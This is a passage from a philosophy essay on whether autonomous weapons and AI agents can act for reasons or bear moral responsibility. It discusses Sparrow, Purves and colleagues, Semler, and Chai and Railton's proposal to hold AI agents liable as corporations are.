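The choice of definition matters most when lives are at stake, as with autonomous weapons. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if such a weapon wrongly killed a civilian, nobody could fairly be held responsible, including the commander and the programmers. He assumed that these weapons would have desires, beliefs and values, at least in a qualified sense. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser rejected this assumption in 2015. They argued that even a weapon that never chose the wrong target would be objectionable, because it could not kill for the right reasons.

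Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who kills only people the rules of war allow him to kill, but is entirely unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, and more so about a policy of recruiting others like him. To act for the right reasons, one must take something to be a reason. T. M. Scanlon thinks this involves something like a belief about what counts in favour of an action, while Mark Schroeder thinks it means that a consideration strikes one as salient. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can have neither attitude. But they accept that this objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, so they don't rule out ever using them.

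Purves and colleagues object that autonomous weapons don't act for the right reasons. Bullets don't either, but nobody objects to them on that ground. Purves and colleagues say that their objection applies to a landmine that selects its victims but not to an ordinary one, because only the first chooses whom to kill. Their argument therefore needs weapons that can choose without having reasons. On Davidson's account, a weapon without beliefs or pro-attitudes doesn't literally choose anything. Dung's profile allows for such weapons, since a system can be goal-directed and efficacious without acting for reasons.

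Purves and colleagues' claim is harder to defend if reasons are facts. Suppose a weapon holds fire when an enemy soldier drops his rifle, is unconscious, or is carrying a wounded man to an ambulance, even in situations its designers had not foreseen. It would be responding to many of the facts that a good soldier responds to. Purves and colleagues would say that it still doesn't take those facts as reasons, but they would have to explain what is missing, and that would reopen the arguments about belief and desire.

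### Why an agent need not be responsible

Longin suggests that if an artificial system counted as an agent, it could be a moral agent and bear responsibility for what it did. But it would have to meet further conditions. If Frankfurt is right that spiders act, acting cannot be enough for responsibility, because nobody blames a spider for killing a fly. Less therefore follows from calling a system an agent when the definition of agency is easier to meet.

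Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines that Tommy destroys Marvin's house. How we should judge this depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for what they do, so an agent can act wrongly without deserving blame. Semler argues that no existing AI system is an agent of either kind, because such systems lack mental states on both interpretationist and representationalist accounts, and also lack moral understanding and the ability to respond to moral reasons. The claim about mental states is more doubtful than the others, since there is now considerable evidence that these systems have representations and persistent goals. But a system could have both and still not understand why it is wrong to leave someone overdrawn.

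Semler also denies that moral agency requires consciousness. Sparrow, by contrast, argued that a weapon that decided whom to kill could still leave nobody to blame, partly because one can't punish a machine.

Chai and Railton suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable as it does corporations. A court can fine a company or break it up without supposing that the company has a unified mind or feels guilty. They say it is enough that an agent can pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and be susceptible to benefits and harms. But a fine works on a company because the company has money to lose and managers who will try not to lose more. The Lyon agent has no money, and a court's decision will not change its weights. To recover her overdraft charges and protect the next customer from the same mistake, the user will have to pursue the people who made the agent.
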